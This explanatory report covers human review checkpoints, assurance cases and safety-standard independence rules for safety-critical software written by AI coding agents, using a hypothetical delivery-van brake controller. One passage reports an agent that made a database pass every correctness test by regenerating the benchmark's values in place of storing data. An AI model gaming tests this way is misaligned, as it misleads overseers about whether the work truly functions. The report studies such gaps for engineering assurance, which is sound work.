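# Human checkpoints and assurance gaps when AI agents write safety-critical software

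## Approval of safety-critical software and the place of human checkpoints

Embedded software runs inside a machine and controls it, such as a car's brake controller, an aircraft's flight computer, an infusion pump or the shutdown system of a chemical plant. It has to work within fixed limits of memory and time, and engineers want the same inputs to produce the same response on every run. If a failure could injure or kill someone, the software is also safety-critical, and its maker must give good grounds for believing it safe before anyone uses it. Much of that effort goes into independent review, in which someone who did not write the requirements, code or tests reads them and signs off on them.

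Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise software over many steps with little human direction, are changing who writes software. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, interviewed ten senior engineers at four companies that develop embedded systems, and found teams already experimenting with chains of agents that implement, compile, test and deploy code. The engineers insisted that agents could not yet work unsupervised on safety-critical products, partly because a language model can give different output from one run to the next. Generating code from a specification is then no longer repeatable, even if the finished code behaves identically every time.

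Some engineers and researchers argue more generally that letting agents continue past checkpoints without human review leaves an unacceptable gap in the assurance that the software is safe. *The End of Code Review* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a person reading agent-written code provides no genuine assurance. This dispute concerns review during development, not how people should supervise an AI that is itself driving or flying.

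### From hazard analysis to release

The brake controller of a delivery van serves as an example here. The driver's foot supplies hydraulic pressure through a mechanical path, and the controller can add or release pressure by itself to stop a wheel locking or to answer a request from automatic emergency braking. One function in its software caps the pressure it may command. The van and its cap are invented, but the hazards are real. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) presents the early safety analysis of such a system, carried out for the US road safety agency following the first edition of the car industry's functional safety standard.

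The work begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a malfunction could put the vehicle in danger. Becker and colleagues found nine, among them braking that nobody asked for and braking that falls short. They then rated each hazard, in one driving situation after another, for the severity of the likely injuries, for how often the situation arises and for how well the people involved could avoid the harm. Those ratings fix the integrity level, a grade that reflects how bad a failure would be and determines how much evidence the maker has to produce. In cars it is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D, with a class below A for hazards that ordinary quality management can handle. (Industrial plant has its own scale, the SIL, and aviation has software levels.)

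A situation is graded ASIL D only if it gets the worst rating on all three counts. If any one rating is a class better, the grade drops to C. Losing control of the vehicle's forward motion while braking hard in heavy traffic at medium speed is graded D. Becker and colleagues graded each hazard by its worst situation, and both unwanted braking and insufficient braking came out as D. A badly chosen pressure cap can contribute to either. Someone has to make the judgements behind these grades and answer for them. For unintended propulsion, two analysts gave the same high-speed situation different controllability ratings, and the study records the disagreement without resolving it.

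The team derives safety goals from the hazards, then requirements from the goals. In this case there were eight goals and 198 requirements, 91 of them for the control module alone. One requires the system to brake the correct wheel with the correct force, at the correct moment and for as long as needed. Several others require the module to check that incoming sensor readings are plausible. Designers decide which parts of the hardware and software will meet each requirement, programmers write the code, and testers run it, first in pieces and later in a vehicle. Throughout, the team maintains traceability, meaning recorded links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it.

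Engineers use testing and review for two separate purposes, verification and validation. Verification checks that an artefact, such as the cap function, meets its requirements. Validation checks that the requirements and the finished system are right for the intended use. A cap function can pass verification and still enforce a limit that is wrong for a loaded van.

People along this route examine and sign the hazard ratings, the requirements, the design, the code, the test cases and their results, a safety assessment of the whole, and the release. Each of these steps is a checkpoint if work may not proceed until a named person has examined and approved the item. Many checkpoints also require independence, meaning that whoever checks an item is not whoever made it. Safety standards specify how much separation each integrity level needs, and they allow some relief when the maker is a software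 tool with tool qualification, which is evidence that people can rely on the tool without checking its output in full.

### The assurance case

An assurance case explains why a project's signatures and test reports, taken together, show that the product is safe. It is called a safety case when safety is the property at issue. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a brake controller can therefore argue only that it is safe in a particular van on particular roads. According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), car makers use such cases to show that they comply with their safety standard, and makers of medical devices use them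 too.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of an assurance argument. The argument starts with a top claim, which is a statement that is either true or false. A strategy explains how that claim breaks down into smaller ones. Evidence supports the smallest claims directly, and assumptions state what the argument takes as given. For the van, the top claim might be that the controller never commands a dangerous pressure, and the strategy is to argue hazard by hazard. The claim for the hazard "insufficient braking" is that the cap always leaves enough pressure for an emergency stop, and the evidence for it is a test report and the signed record of a code review. One assumption is that the sensors deliver fresh readings.

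Assurance is justified confidence, based on all this evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. An assurance gap is the difference between the confidence a safety claim needs and the confidence its evidence supports. Some gap is normal. The University of York's *Assurance deficits* explains that deficits always exist because nobody has complete knowledge of a system and its environment, and that the task is to keep them from posing an unacceptable risk. An engineer who finds one can change the design, restrict how people use the system, gather more information, or accept the risk. A gap alone is therefore weak evidence against software written by coding agents or by anyone else.

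Herd and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on confidence, using a calculus called subjective logic. Count *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, and add a constant *W*, usually 2, that stands for initial ignorance. Then

belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W).

With 18 favourable pieces of evidence and none against, belief is 0.9 and uncertainty is 0.1. If a maker drops human reviews and loses ten of those pieces, belief falls to 0.8 and uncertainty doubles to 0.2. Disbelief stays at zero because nobody has found a fault, but there is less reason to think that none exists. The counts are simplified, since a careful review and a careless one would each score one, but the arithmetic keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence of danger. The method also has different rules for combining evidence depending on whether the sources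 overlap. If one agent misreads a requirement and writes both the code and the tests from that misreading, counting the passing tests as independent support overstates the confidence they can give.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why even flawless verification cannot guarantee that software will do what people want in the real world. Written requirements only approximate what people want, and the test environment only approximates the world. In one of the paper's cases, an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. Its version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test because it regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. No requirement stated that the database must store what users put in it. A mathematical proof would not have caught the problem, since a proof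 covers only the stated requirements under the stated assumptions.

Krentsel and colleagues conclude that people must keep authority over critical judgements. Their argument is a good reason to have a person approve requirements and judge how the product behaves. It is a much weaker reason to have a person read the code, because by their own account a sound proof could, in principle, fully check code against fixed requirements.

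### One change to the brake controller, three arrangements

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to let the pressure cap rise with the van's load, so that a full van can brake as hard as it needs to. The agent amends the requirement, rewrites the function and adds tests. But it doesn't handle loss of the load signal, so if the signal drops out, the code keeps using the last value it received. Becker and colleagues include a very similar cause in their list of ways a brake controller can fail, in which an algorithm stays in its previous state because it has no updated data. If the signal fails while the van is empty and the driver then loads it, the cap stays too low and the van brakes too weakly in an automatic emergency stop, which is an ASIL D hazard.

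In the arrangement closest to established practice, a person approves the requirements, the code and the tests separately. If the requirements omit what should happen when a signal is lost, the person approving them may ask about it, the code reviewer may notice that no branch handles it, and the person approving the tests may see that none of them cuts the signal. Any of the three could miss the omission, and they are more likely to miss it together if they all work from the same incomplete requirement. The volume of agent-written code makes such oversights more likely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code.

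If approval at release is the only human checkpoint kept, an agent carries the change from request to finished package, a second agent reviews it, and a person receives a summary showing that every test passed and no findings are open. The omission does not appear in that summary because no test covered it. The person can still catch it by asking about lost signals, or by using a seeded fault, a known fault put into software on purpose to measure whether the checks find it. A version of the software that ignores a dead load sensor would pass the agent's tests, which would show that the tests are weak.

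*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a working system run in much this way, except that a person approved the plan as well as the release. An operator with no formal training in software used coding agents to build a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Agents wrote the code and other agents reviewed it. The operator tried the result on a private copy and decided what went live. She did not trust tests merely because they passed, and had targeted failures recreated to see whether the tests caught them. Several of the automated checks were misleading. Backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate without counting checks that had returned no result. The study covers one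 operator and one platform, whose software is very different from a brake controller's, and it does not establish whether the workflow produced fewer defects or more. But a person approving a release of the van's software would depend on the same kinds of report.

With no approval step, the tests pass and an automated pipeline sends the update to every van. The fault and the automated checks are the same as before, but no person has a chance to notice the fault, and there is no record of human judgement to cite in the assurance case. The remaining record is whatever the agents and tools have logged, and in *From Delegation to Action Approval* only 41 of the 203 developers reported logging or auditing agent actions.

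Both reduced arrangements allow autonomy beyond the checkpoints, meaning that agent work reaches a later stage, or the product, without the human examination the process assumes. A manufacturer could compare all three arrangements by their escape rate, the share of faults that pass every check and reach the released software.

### Autonomy and capability

Agents vary a good deal in how much they do unasked. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes six levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars. At Level 0 a person types everything. A Level 1 tool completes the line the programmer is typing, and a Level 2 tool turns a description of the cap function into a block of code. The van's agent is at Level 3. Given a technical goal, such as letting the cap rise with load, it plans and carries out changes across code and documents. At Level 4 the system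 receives a broad mandate within one domain, such as keeping the brake software reliable, and decides for itself that the cap needs changing. Level 5 extends this to any domain.

This ladder uses a single scale for what systems can do and what they do unasked, but questions about checkpoints require separating the two. Capability is what the agent can do well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers have it operate without a user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision. A weak agent left running unattended therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action.

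In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil, with five levels of capability and five of permission. An agent's capability sets only the maximum permission it can receive. They place advanced coding agents at the fourth level of capability, but expect most real applications to stay within the lowest three levels of permission. At the third permission level, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible, or have some other means of limiting the damage. They say an agent that commits code to a repository meets this condition because someone can undo the commit, but an agent that issues control commands to a chemical process does not.

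The van's software crosses that line at release. Until then, an engineer can discard the agent's work without endangering anyone. After release, an update can replace a bad cap but cannot undo a crash. Reversibility is therefore a reason to keep a person at the release checkpoint, but a fairly weak reason to keep one at every earlier stage. However, a person who has seen none of the earlier work may not know enough to decide on the release.

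### Three readings of "unacceptable"

The claim under test is that giving AI agents autonomy beyond the human checkpoints leaves an unacceptable assurance gap in safety-critical software. Much of the disagreement about this claim arises because "unacceptable" can mean at least three things.

- **Missing evidence.** The gap is unacceptable because a piece of evidence that the rules require, such as an independent person's review of the code, does not exist.
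- **Excess risk.** The gap is unacceptable because the risk that remains is above a tolerable limit.
- **More escapes.** The gap is unacceptable because more faults get through than under present practice.

Railway engineers already work with a similar division. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lets a company show that the risk of a significant change is acceptable by applying codes of practice, by explicit risk estimation, or by comparison with a similar reference system. The match is inexact in one respect, because the regulation requires a reference system to have proved acceptably safe in use, and nobody should assume that current human review of brake software has met that standard.

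The car industry tends to treat missing evidence as a proxy for excess risk. Becker and colleagues explain that the industry's standard defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's moral concepts, but in practice a maker deals with it by following the standard's recommendations. This proxy is convenient because an assessor can spot a missing review record far more easily than anyone can measure the risk of a rare brake failure. It works as long as the recommended steps reduce risk, and the two sides dispute whether human review of agent-written code still does.

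In the van example, the claim can be false on one reading and true on another. Suppose the van's maker seeds 500 faults into the brake software. When people approve the requirements, code and tests, 50 faults escape. When people approve only the release, but agents review one another's work and run far more tests, 20 escape. The claim is then false on the more-escapes reading, but it is still true on the missing-evidence reading if the standard requires an independent person to review the code. The reverse can also happen, because reviewers who face thousands of lines a day may sign every item at a glance, which leaves a complete file while the escape rate rises.

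Risk can rise even when the escape rate, the share of faults that checks miss, falls, because risk depends on the number of faults that reach the road. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a year and one in ten contains a fault. At an escape rate of 10 per cent, two of the 20 faults reach the vans. If agents make 2,000 changes with the same density of faults, eight reach the vans even at an escape rate of 4 per cent, four times as many as before. Whether the risk then exceeds a tolerable limit depends on how many of the eight could hurt someone, how often the conditions that trigger them arise, and what other protections are in place. For example, Becker and colleagues' study includes a requirement that losing the electronic part of the brake system must not interfere with the mechanical path from the pedal. With enough protection of that kind, the risk could stay under the limit even if more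 faults escaped.

*The End of Code Review* bears mainly on the more-escapes reading, because it argues that agents do at least as well as human reviewers at everything review is for. If that is right, a maker who drops the human reviewer would not let through more of the faults that reviewers look for. The maker would still lack a required document until the people who write the standards changed the requirement.

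## What the standards require for verification and validation

The wording of the standards determines whether skipping a human checkpoint leaves required evidence missing. Five standards matter most: DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 61508 for industrial plant, IEC 62304 for medical devices and EN 50716 for railways. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that covers software, presents the car standard as an adaptation of IEC 61508, and the rail standard uses the same safety integrity level (SIL) scale as IEC 61508. The five standards differ on who or what may do the checking.

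These standards are not laws in themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C through an advisory circular. *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024), by the FAA and the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, explains that such a circular describes an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but not the only way. EASA's equivalent document has the same status. An aircraft maker can therefore use a different method if the authority accepts it.

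### Aviation: DO-178C

Before a team applies DO-178C, a safety assessment of the aircraft's systems determines the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect sets the software level.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
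| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries among passengers, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is a result that the maker must demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, publishes the same totals but counts 33, 21 and 8 objectives with independence at Levels A to C. The lower figures fit the standard's own tables better. At Levels C and D, those tables require independence only for quality assurance objectives, five at Level C and two at Level D. Level C software still needs code reviews, but the programmer may do them.

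DO-178C largely lets teams choose how to organize their work. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a Level A project that worked in short repeated cycles and used an independent test team. The project met all the Level A objectives, and its defect density was less than half that of a comparable project run in the traditional sequence. A comparison of two projects cannot show that the cycles caused the lower defect density. The cycles also increased verification and validation effort, because the team had to repeat checks in each one. A team whose coding agent changes the software every day would have to repeat checks far more often.

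According to FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), teams review and analyse the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements, the architecture, the source code and the integrated result. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level ones are detailed enough to write code from. A review is a qualitative judgement of correctness, usually guided by a checklist, while an analysis produces repeatable evidence. Teams then run tests with normal inputs and "robustness" tests with abnormal ones. In the delivery van example, a tester writing robustness tests for the pressure cap would have good reason to cut the load signal, even if the requirement didn't mention it.

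LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another tool vendor, summarises the independence rules in DO-178C and its companion, DO-248C. At Levels A and B, objectives that call for independence require someone other than an item's developer to verify it. The person who writes the code may not write the tests based on its low-level requirements, but may write those based on high-level requirements. The verifier can work for the same company and report to the same manager as the developer. The rules are meant to stop a single misreading from affecting both the design and its verification. The van example has this weakness because one agent wrote the requirement, the code and the tests.

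DO-178C rarely explains what a particular review contributes, so it is hard to decide whether an agent's review would serve the same purpose as a person's. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the assurance case implicit in the standard and found it difficult to identify the warrants, which are the reasons why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion.

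### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then run them on a copy of the software that records which parts execute. If the tests never run some of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision in the code to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Conditions are the elementary true-or-false parts of a decision.

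Suppose the van's software may raise the pressure cap only if the load signal is valid and either the van is heavily loaded or a trailer is attached:

raise cap = valid AND (heavy OR trailer)

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Valid | Heavy | Trailer | Raise cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
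| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the signal is valid, and their outcomes differ. Tests 1 and 3 likewise isolate the effect of the heavy load, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the effect of the trailer. In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, far fewer than its 2ⁿ combinations. Decision coverage would need only two tests, such as 1 and 2.

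Full MC/DC can still miss a dangerous mistake. If the programmer leaves out the brackets, C evaluates the expression as (valid AND heavy) OR trailer, so the cap can rise on an invalid signal whenever a trailer is attached. The wrong code passes all four tests, which still give it full MC/DC. If the tester replaces test 4 with one that has a heavy van, a trailer and an invalid signal, coverage of the wrong code stays complete, but the new test fails and exposes the fault.

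Code coverage is even weaker at catching omissions. The van's agent wrote no check for a lost load signal, so the code had no branch for that case, and the agent's tests could have reached full coverage at every level without testing it.

### A worked example: the collision-avoidance project

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full record of this evidence. It describes software that lets an unmanned aircraft detect other traffic, judge the risk of collision and command an avoiding manoeuvre. The team aimed for Level B, but this was a research project and no authority certified the result.

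The team broke 19 system requirements down into 16 high-level and 32 low-level requirements and recorded how these linked to each other and to the code. They also modelled the requirements in Alloy, a tool that searches for situations in which a stated property fails. It found one in which the system identified a collision threat but no avoiding manoeuvre followed. Two requirements were vague about when a manoeuvre should start and which threat should come first, so the team rewrote them and added two more. Alloy caught the missing manoeuvre, an omission much like the missing load-signal check in the van, only because someone had stated that every threat must lead to a manoeuvre.

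An independent reviewer, who had not drafted the high-level requirements, then went through them with a checklist based on the DO-178C objectives. The completed form lists the reviewer, the version under review and an answer for each objective. It also records that some requirements were inaccurate or impossible to verify at first, and that the team corrected them. A similar review of the architecture found that the diagrams were missing inputs.

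A commercial tool generated most of the C code from a graphical model, and the team wrote the code that joined the parts. They checked both kinds of code. A static analyser found breaches of a coding standard, which the team fixed. Experts reviewed the code against the requirements. All 44 test cases passed, and the team checked the expected outputs by hand. They also used a model checker to explore the program's possible executions within set limits.

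Automatic code generation added verification work. In the first coverage run, the tests reached 62 per cent of the statements and 39 per cent of the decision outcomes in the manoeuvre-selection file. Zrelli and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to support functions that the generator inserted, including one that checks for invalid numbers. At Level B, the team would have to cover those functions with tests or justify the gap. Zrelli and colleagues expected more test cases to improve the figures, but the report gives no final coverage for that file.

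The summary of results is more reassuring than the details behind it. It marks every coding objective as 100 per cent fulfilled, including the one on whether the output of software integration is complete and correct, although the team acknowledges that it did not fully carry out integration. It also marks two objectives on configuration data as fulfilled, although the team left producing that data to future work. A person who approved only the release might see just a summary like this one.

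### Cars: ISO 26262

The car standard bases its ASIL grades on the hazard ratings described earlier, and the van's pressure cap falls under ASIL D. Part 6 lists 14 methods for verifying each small unit of software, with a recommendation level for each. In the table, ++ means highly recommended, + means recommended and o means no recommendation for or against. The last three rows come from a separate list of coverage measures.

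| Method or measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Pair programming; static analysis by abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Static code analysis; requirements-based test; interface test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Control-flow analysis; data-flow analysis; semi-formal verification; comparison of model and code | + | + | ++ | ++ |
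| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Fault-injection test; resource-usage evaluation | + | + | + | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

In a walk-through, the author usually leads colleagues through the code. An inspection is more formal and follows a set procedure. The 14 methods are alternatives, so inspection is not compulsory for the van. The maker has to choose a suitable combination, should prefer the more strongly recommended methods, and must explain why the combination is sufficient. A maker could in principle replace human inspection of agent-written code with analysis and testing, but an assessor could find the explanation inadequate.

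Part 2, on safety management, contains the firmer rules on people. It requires "confirmation measures", which are checks on the main safety documents and on the process as a whole, and defines levels of independence for the person who carries them out.

- **I0:** the check is advisable, and anyone who does it must be a different person from the author.
- **I1:** the check is compulsory, and a different person must do it.
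- **I2:** that person must also come from outside the team, with a different immediate superior.
- **I3:** that person must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

Confirmation of the hazard analysis needs I3 independence at every ASIL. The overall functional safety assessment has no independence requirement at ASIL A, but needs I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. The standard does not require confirmation of the source code. For the van, it is therefore stricter about who examines the hazard ratings than about who reads the cap function.

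### Industrial plant, medical devices and rail

In IEC 61508, the SIL depends on how much a safety function has to reduce risk. A shutdown system is SIL 3 if its maximum allowed failure rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 demands. Nobody can demonstrate such a rate for software by reading it, so the SIL determines which techniques developers should use. The standard highly recommends full statement coverage from SIL 2, full branch coverage from SIL 3, full MC/DC at SIL 4, and formal inspections at SIL 3 and 4. A maker that leaves out a highly recommended technique should explain why and agree the reasons with the assessor.

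The required independence of the assessor also rises with the SIL. SIL 1 requires only an independent person, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and 3, the choice depends partly on the design's complexity and novelty and on the maker's experience with similar designs. A plant's first shutdown system written by coding agents might well call for the stricter option. IEC 61508 also advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 2 and above, but that entry concerns a system correcting itself while it runs, not an agent writing its code.

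IEC 62304 grades medical software by the harm it could cause, from Class A, where no injury is possible, to Class C, where death or serious injury is possible (in aviation, A is the worst grade). Makers of Class B and C software must verify each unit against acceptance criteria, and Class C adds further criteria and a detailed design. The standard does not require the verifier to be someone other than the programmer. It leaves validation of the finished device to other standards. One of these, IEC 60601-1 for electrical equipment, requires the person responsible for validating a programmable system to be independent of the design team.

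*General Principles of Software Validation*, nonbinding guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2002, recommends independent review, especially for higher-risk products. It suggests that a company can use its own staff if they had no part in the design. US regulations used to require every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. In February 2026 the FDA replaced those regulations with ones based on the international quality standard ISO 13485, which has no equally explicit requirement.

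Railway rules are the most specific about people. EN 50716 grades software as "basic integrity" or SIL 1 to 4. It relies heavily on defined roles, including designer, implementer, tester, verifier, validator and assessor. The company must name the people who fill these roles and show that they are competent. At SIL 3 and 4, the verifier may not be the designer, implementer or tester of the same software, and the project manager may not influence the validator's decision. A separate assessor judges the software and the process. An agent could do much of the work in these roles, but the standard assumes that a competent person holds each one.

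### Where a person is necessary

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation. For verification, this means that someone other than the item's developer does the work, or that a tool achieves the equivalent of the human activity. This wording doesn't support a blanket claim that a person must read every line of flight software. LDRA, which sells verification tools, goes further and says that properly qualified tools can provide independence without separate personnel. Under the definition, a tool can do so only if it achieves the equivalent of the human activity. Whether a coding agent could meet that condition is a question of tool qualification.

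A second agent may not count as independent of the first. LDRA reports that the purpose of independence is to stop one misinterpretation from spreading into both design and verification. Two agents built on the same language model and given the same incomplete requirement could easily misread it in the same way. Assigning one of them to review the other's work divides the tasks but does little to remove the shared causes of error. Two people trained in the same company can share mistakes too, so the difference between agents and people is one of degree.

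The definition is also unclear about who the developer is when an agent writes the code. Read literally, it allows an engineer to describe a change, have the agent implement it, and then verify the result, because the engineer did not write the code. But if the engineer misunderstood the need when describing the change, the review will probably repeat the misunderstanding. The safer reading treats the engineer and the agent together as the developer and has someone else verify their work.

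Quality assurance is harder to hand to a tool. Under DO-178C, its independence includes the authority to ensure that people correct problems. Software can block a release when a check fails, but someone in the company has to give it that power and answer for any decision to override it. In the other domains, the clearest requirements for a person also apply outside code reading, to confirmation measures in cars, safety assessment in industrial plant, validation of medical electrical equipment, and the named roles in rail.

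If "gap" means missing evidence, the claim of an unacceptable gap is true for some checkpoints and doubtful for others. If the van's maker keeps only the approval at release, it lacks the independent confirmation of the hazard analysis and the safety assessment that ISO 26262 requires for an ASIL D function. If it drops only the human code inspection, it might still comply, provided it can justify the methods that replace the inspection. *The End of Code Review*, which argues against having people read agent-written code, therefore conflicts less with the car standard than it may appear to, but it is much harder to reconcile with the railway standard.

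### How aviation could accept a different standard

EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023) sets out how the two aviation authorities would judge a replacement for DO-178C. It reduces the existing software and electronic hardware standards to twenty criteria, which its task force calls the Abstraction Layer. Each states a goal without prescribing a method. One requires a process that establishes a complete and correct understanding of what the software should do, with a check for omissions. Others cover design, verification, unintended functions, tools, changes and problem reports.

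The criteria define independence more broadly than DO-178C does. Their definition, adapted from the hardware standard DO-254, calls for objective evaluation "either by someone or by something" other than what produced the item. The stated concern is that errors can be missed when the same person or tool performs a step and then checks it. At Levels A and B, both the checks on each step and the final verification must be independent. A separate criterion requires independent confirmation, which can rely on samples of the work, that the team followed its plans.

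This wording leaves more room for an automated reviewer than any of the five standards does, but it would not let one agent approve its own output. The criterion on tools also requires that either the maker qualifies the tool or an independent check can detect any error the tool could introduce or overlook. The criteria also call for plans that teams can apply consistently, whoever carries them out. This doesn't require identical code every time, since two programmers wouldn't produce it either, but a maker using agents would have to show that the agents' varying output always goes through the same controls.

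The document excludes artificial intelligence and machine learning, which it says need new methods of "learning assurance". That phrase suggests the exclusion was meant for trained models aboard aircraft, not agents that write conventional code. But the exclusion does not make this distinction, so a maker could not safely assume that it applies only to onboard models.

A company also could not simply submit its own agent-based process for assessment, because EASA and FAA limit the criteria to standards and publicly available methods and do not expect authorities to apply them to an individual product. Industry would first choose a candidate, and a working group that includes the authorities would assess it and identify gaps. A feasibility phase would then test the candidate through practical examples, research or pilot certification projects. Next, the authorities would draft standard ways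 of closing the gaps and try them on real projects. They would consider recognising the new standard alongside DO-178C only after these steps.

The task force tried its criteria on ISO 26262, the car standard, and judged the trial a success, but that does not amount to accepting the standard for aircraft. A company can still negotiate a special method with its authority for a single project. EASA and FAA describe the formal documents that record such agreements.

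### Editions and requirements compared

The requirements above come from DO-178C (2011), ISO 26262 (2018), IEC 61508 (2010), IEC 62304 (with its 2015 amendment) and EN 50716 (2023), which replaced separate standards for signalling and on-board software. The responsible committees have been drafting new editions of ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and IEC 62304. For aviation, EUROCAE's *Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS)* lists papers that clarify the existing texts, including one on alternative development approaches and one on the effects of tool qualification.

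| Domain | Human act required | Independence required | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (DO-178C) | Quality assurance with authority to secure corrections; verification by a person unless a tool achieves equivalence | For marked verification objectives at Levels A and B; for quality assurance at Levels A to D | Review records, traceability data, test results, coverage analysis, quality assurance records |
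| Cars (ISO 26262) | Confirmation of the main safety documents and, at higher ASILs, a safety assessment | From a different person to a different department, depending on the item and ASIL | Verification reports, reasons for the chosen methods, confirmation reports, safety case |
| Industrial plant (IEC 61508) | Functional safety assessment | From a person at SIL 1 to an organisation at SIL 4 | Verification and validation records, reasons for omitted techniques, assessment report |
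| Medical devices (IEC 62304, IEC 60601-1, FDA guidance) | Responsibility for validation of programmable electrical equipment | Outside the design team for that validation; none specified for unit verification | Risk management file, unit and system test records, validation report |
| Rail (EN 50716) | Work by named, competent people in defined roles, including verifier, validator and assessor | Separation of roles, strictest at SIL 3 and 4 | Records of roles and competence, verification and validation reports, assessment report |

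## When a tool's output may go unreviewed

Few engineers inspect the machine code a compiler produces or recount the statements a coverage tool reports as tested. Safety standards permit this under certain conditions, and the same conditions determine whether people may stop reviewing what a coding agent writes. ISO 26262, DO-178C and IEC 61508 all start with the damage a faulty tool could do, but they differ in how much credit they give for other checks that would catch its mistakes.

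### Three sets of rules for trusting tools

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the car safety standard, a team classifies each use of a tool. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that a tool's classification therefore depends on the project. The team gives each use two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither put an error into the safety-related product nor let one go unnoticed, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that the surrounding process would prevent or catch the malfunction, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. Together, the ratings determine the tool confidence level, or TCL.

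| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Siemens, which sells design tools, describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, and a tool at that level needs no qualification. That confidence is in the tool and the checks around it together, so the tool itself may be poor.

At TCL2 and TCL3 the team must qualify the tool, using a suitable combination of four methods. As before, ++ means highly recommended and + means recommended.

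| Qualification method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Evaluation of how the vendor developed the tool | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Validation of the tool against its own requirements | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development of the tool to a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ |

Because the TCL depends on the whole process, a team can often avoid qualification by adding checks. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed a working chain of 37 automotive development tools. At first, 11 of the tools needed qualification. They then added checks, most of which took little effort, such as having someone inspect a log of compiler calls. After that, only one tool needed qualification.

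In aviation, by contrast, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and its output goes unverified, according to *FTP 1055*, a paper on the standard's tool rules. DO-178C then uses three criteria, together with the software level, to set the tool qualification level (TQL), as AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
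|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output becomes part of the flight software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and its result also justifies cutting other verification or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
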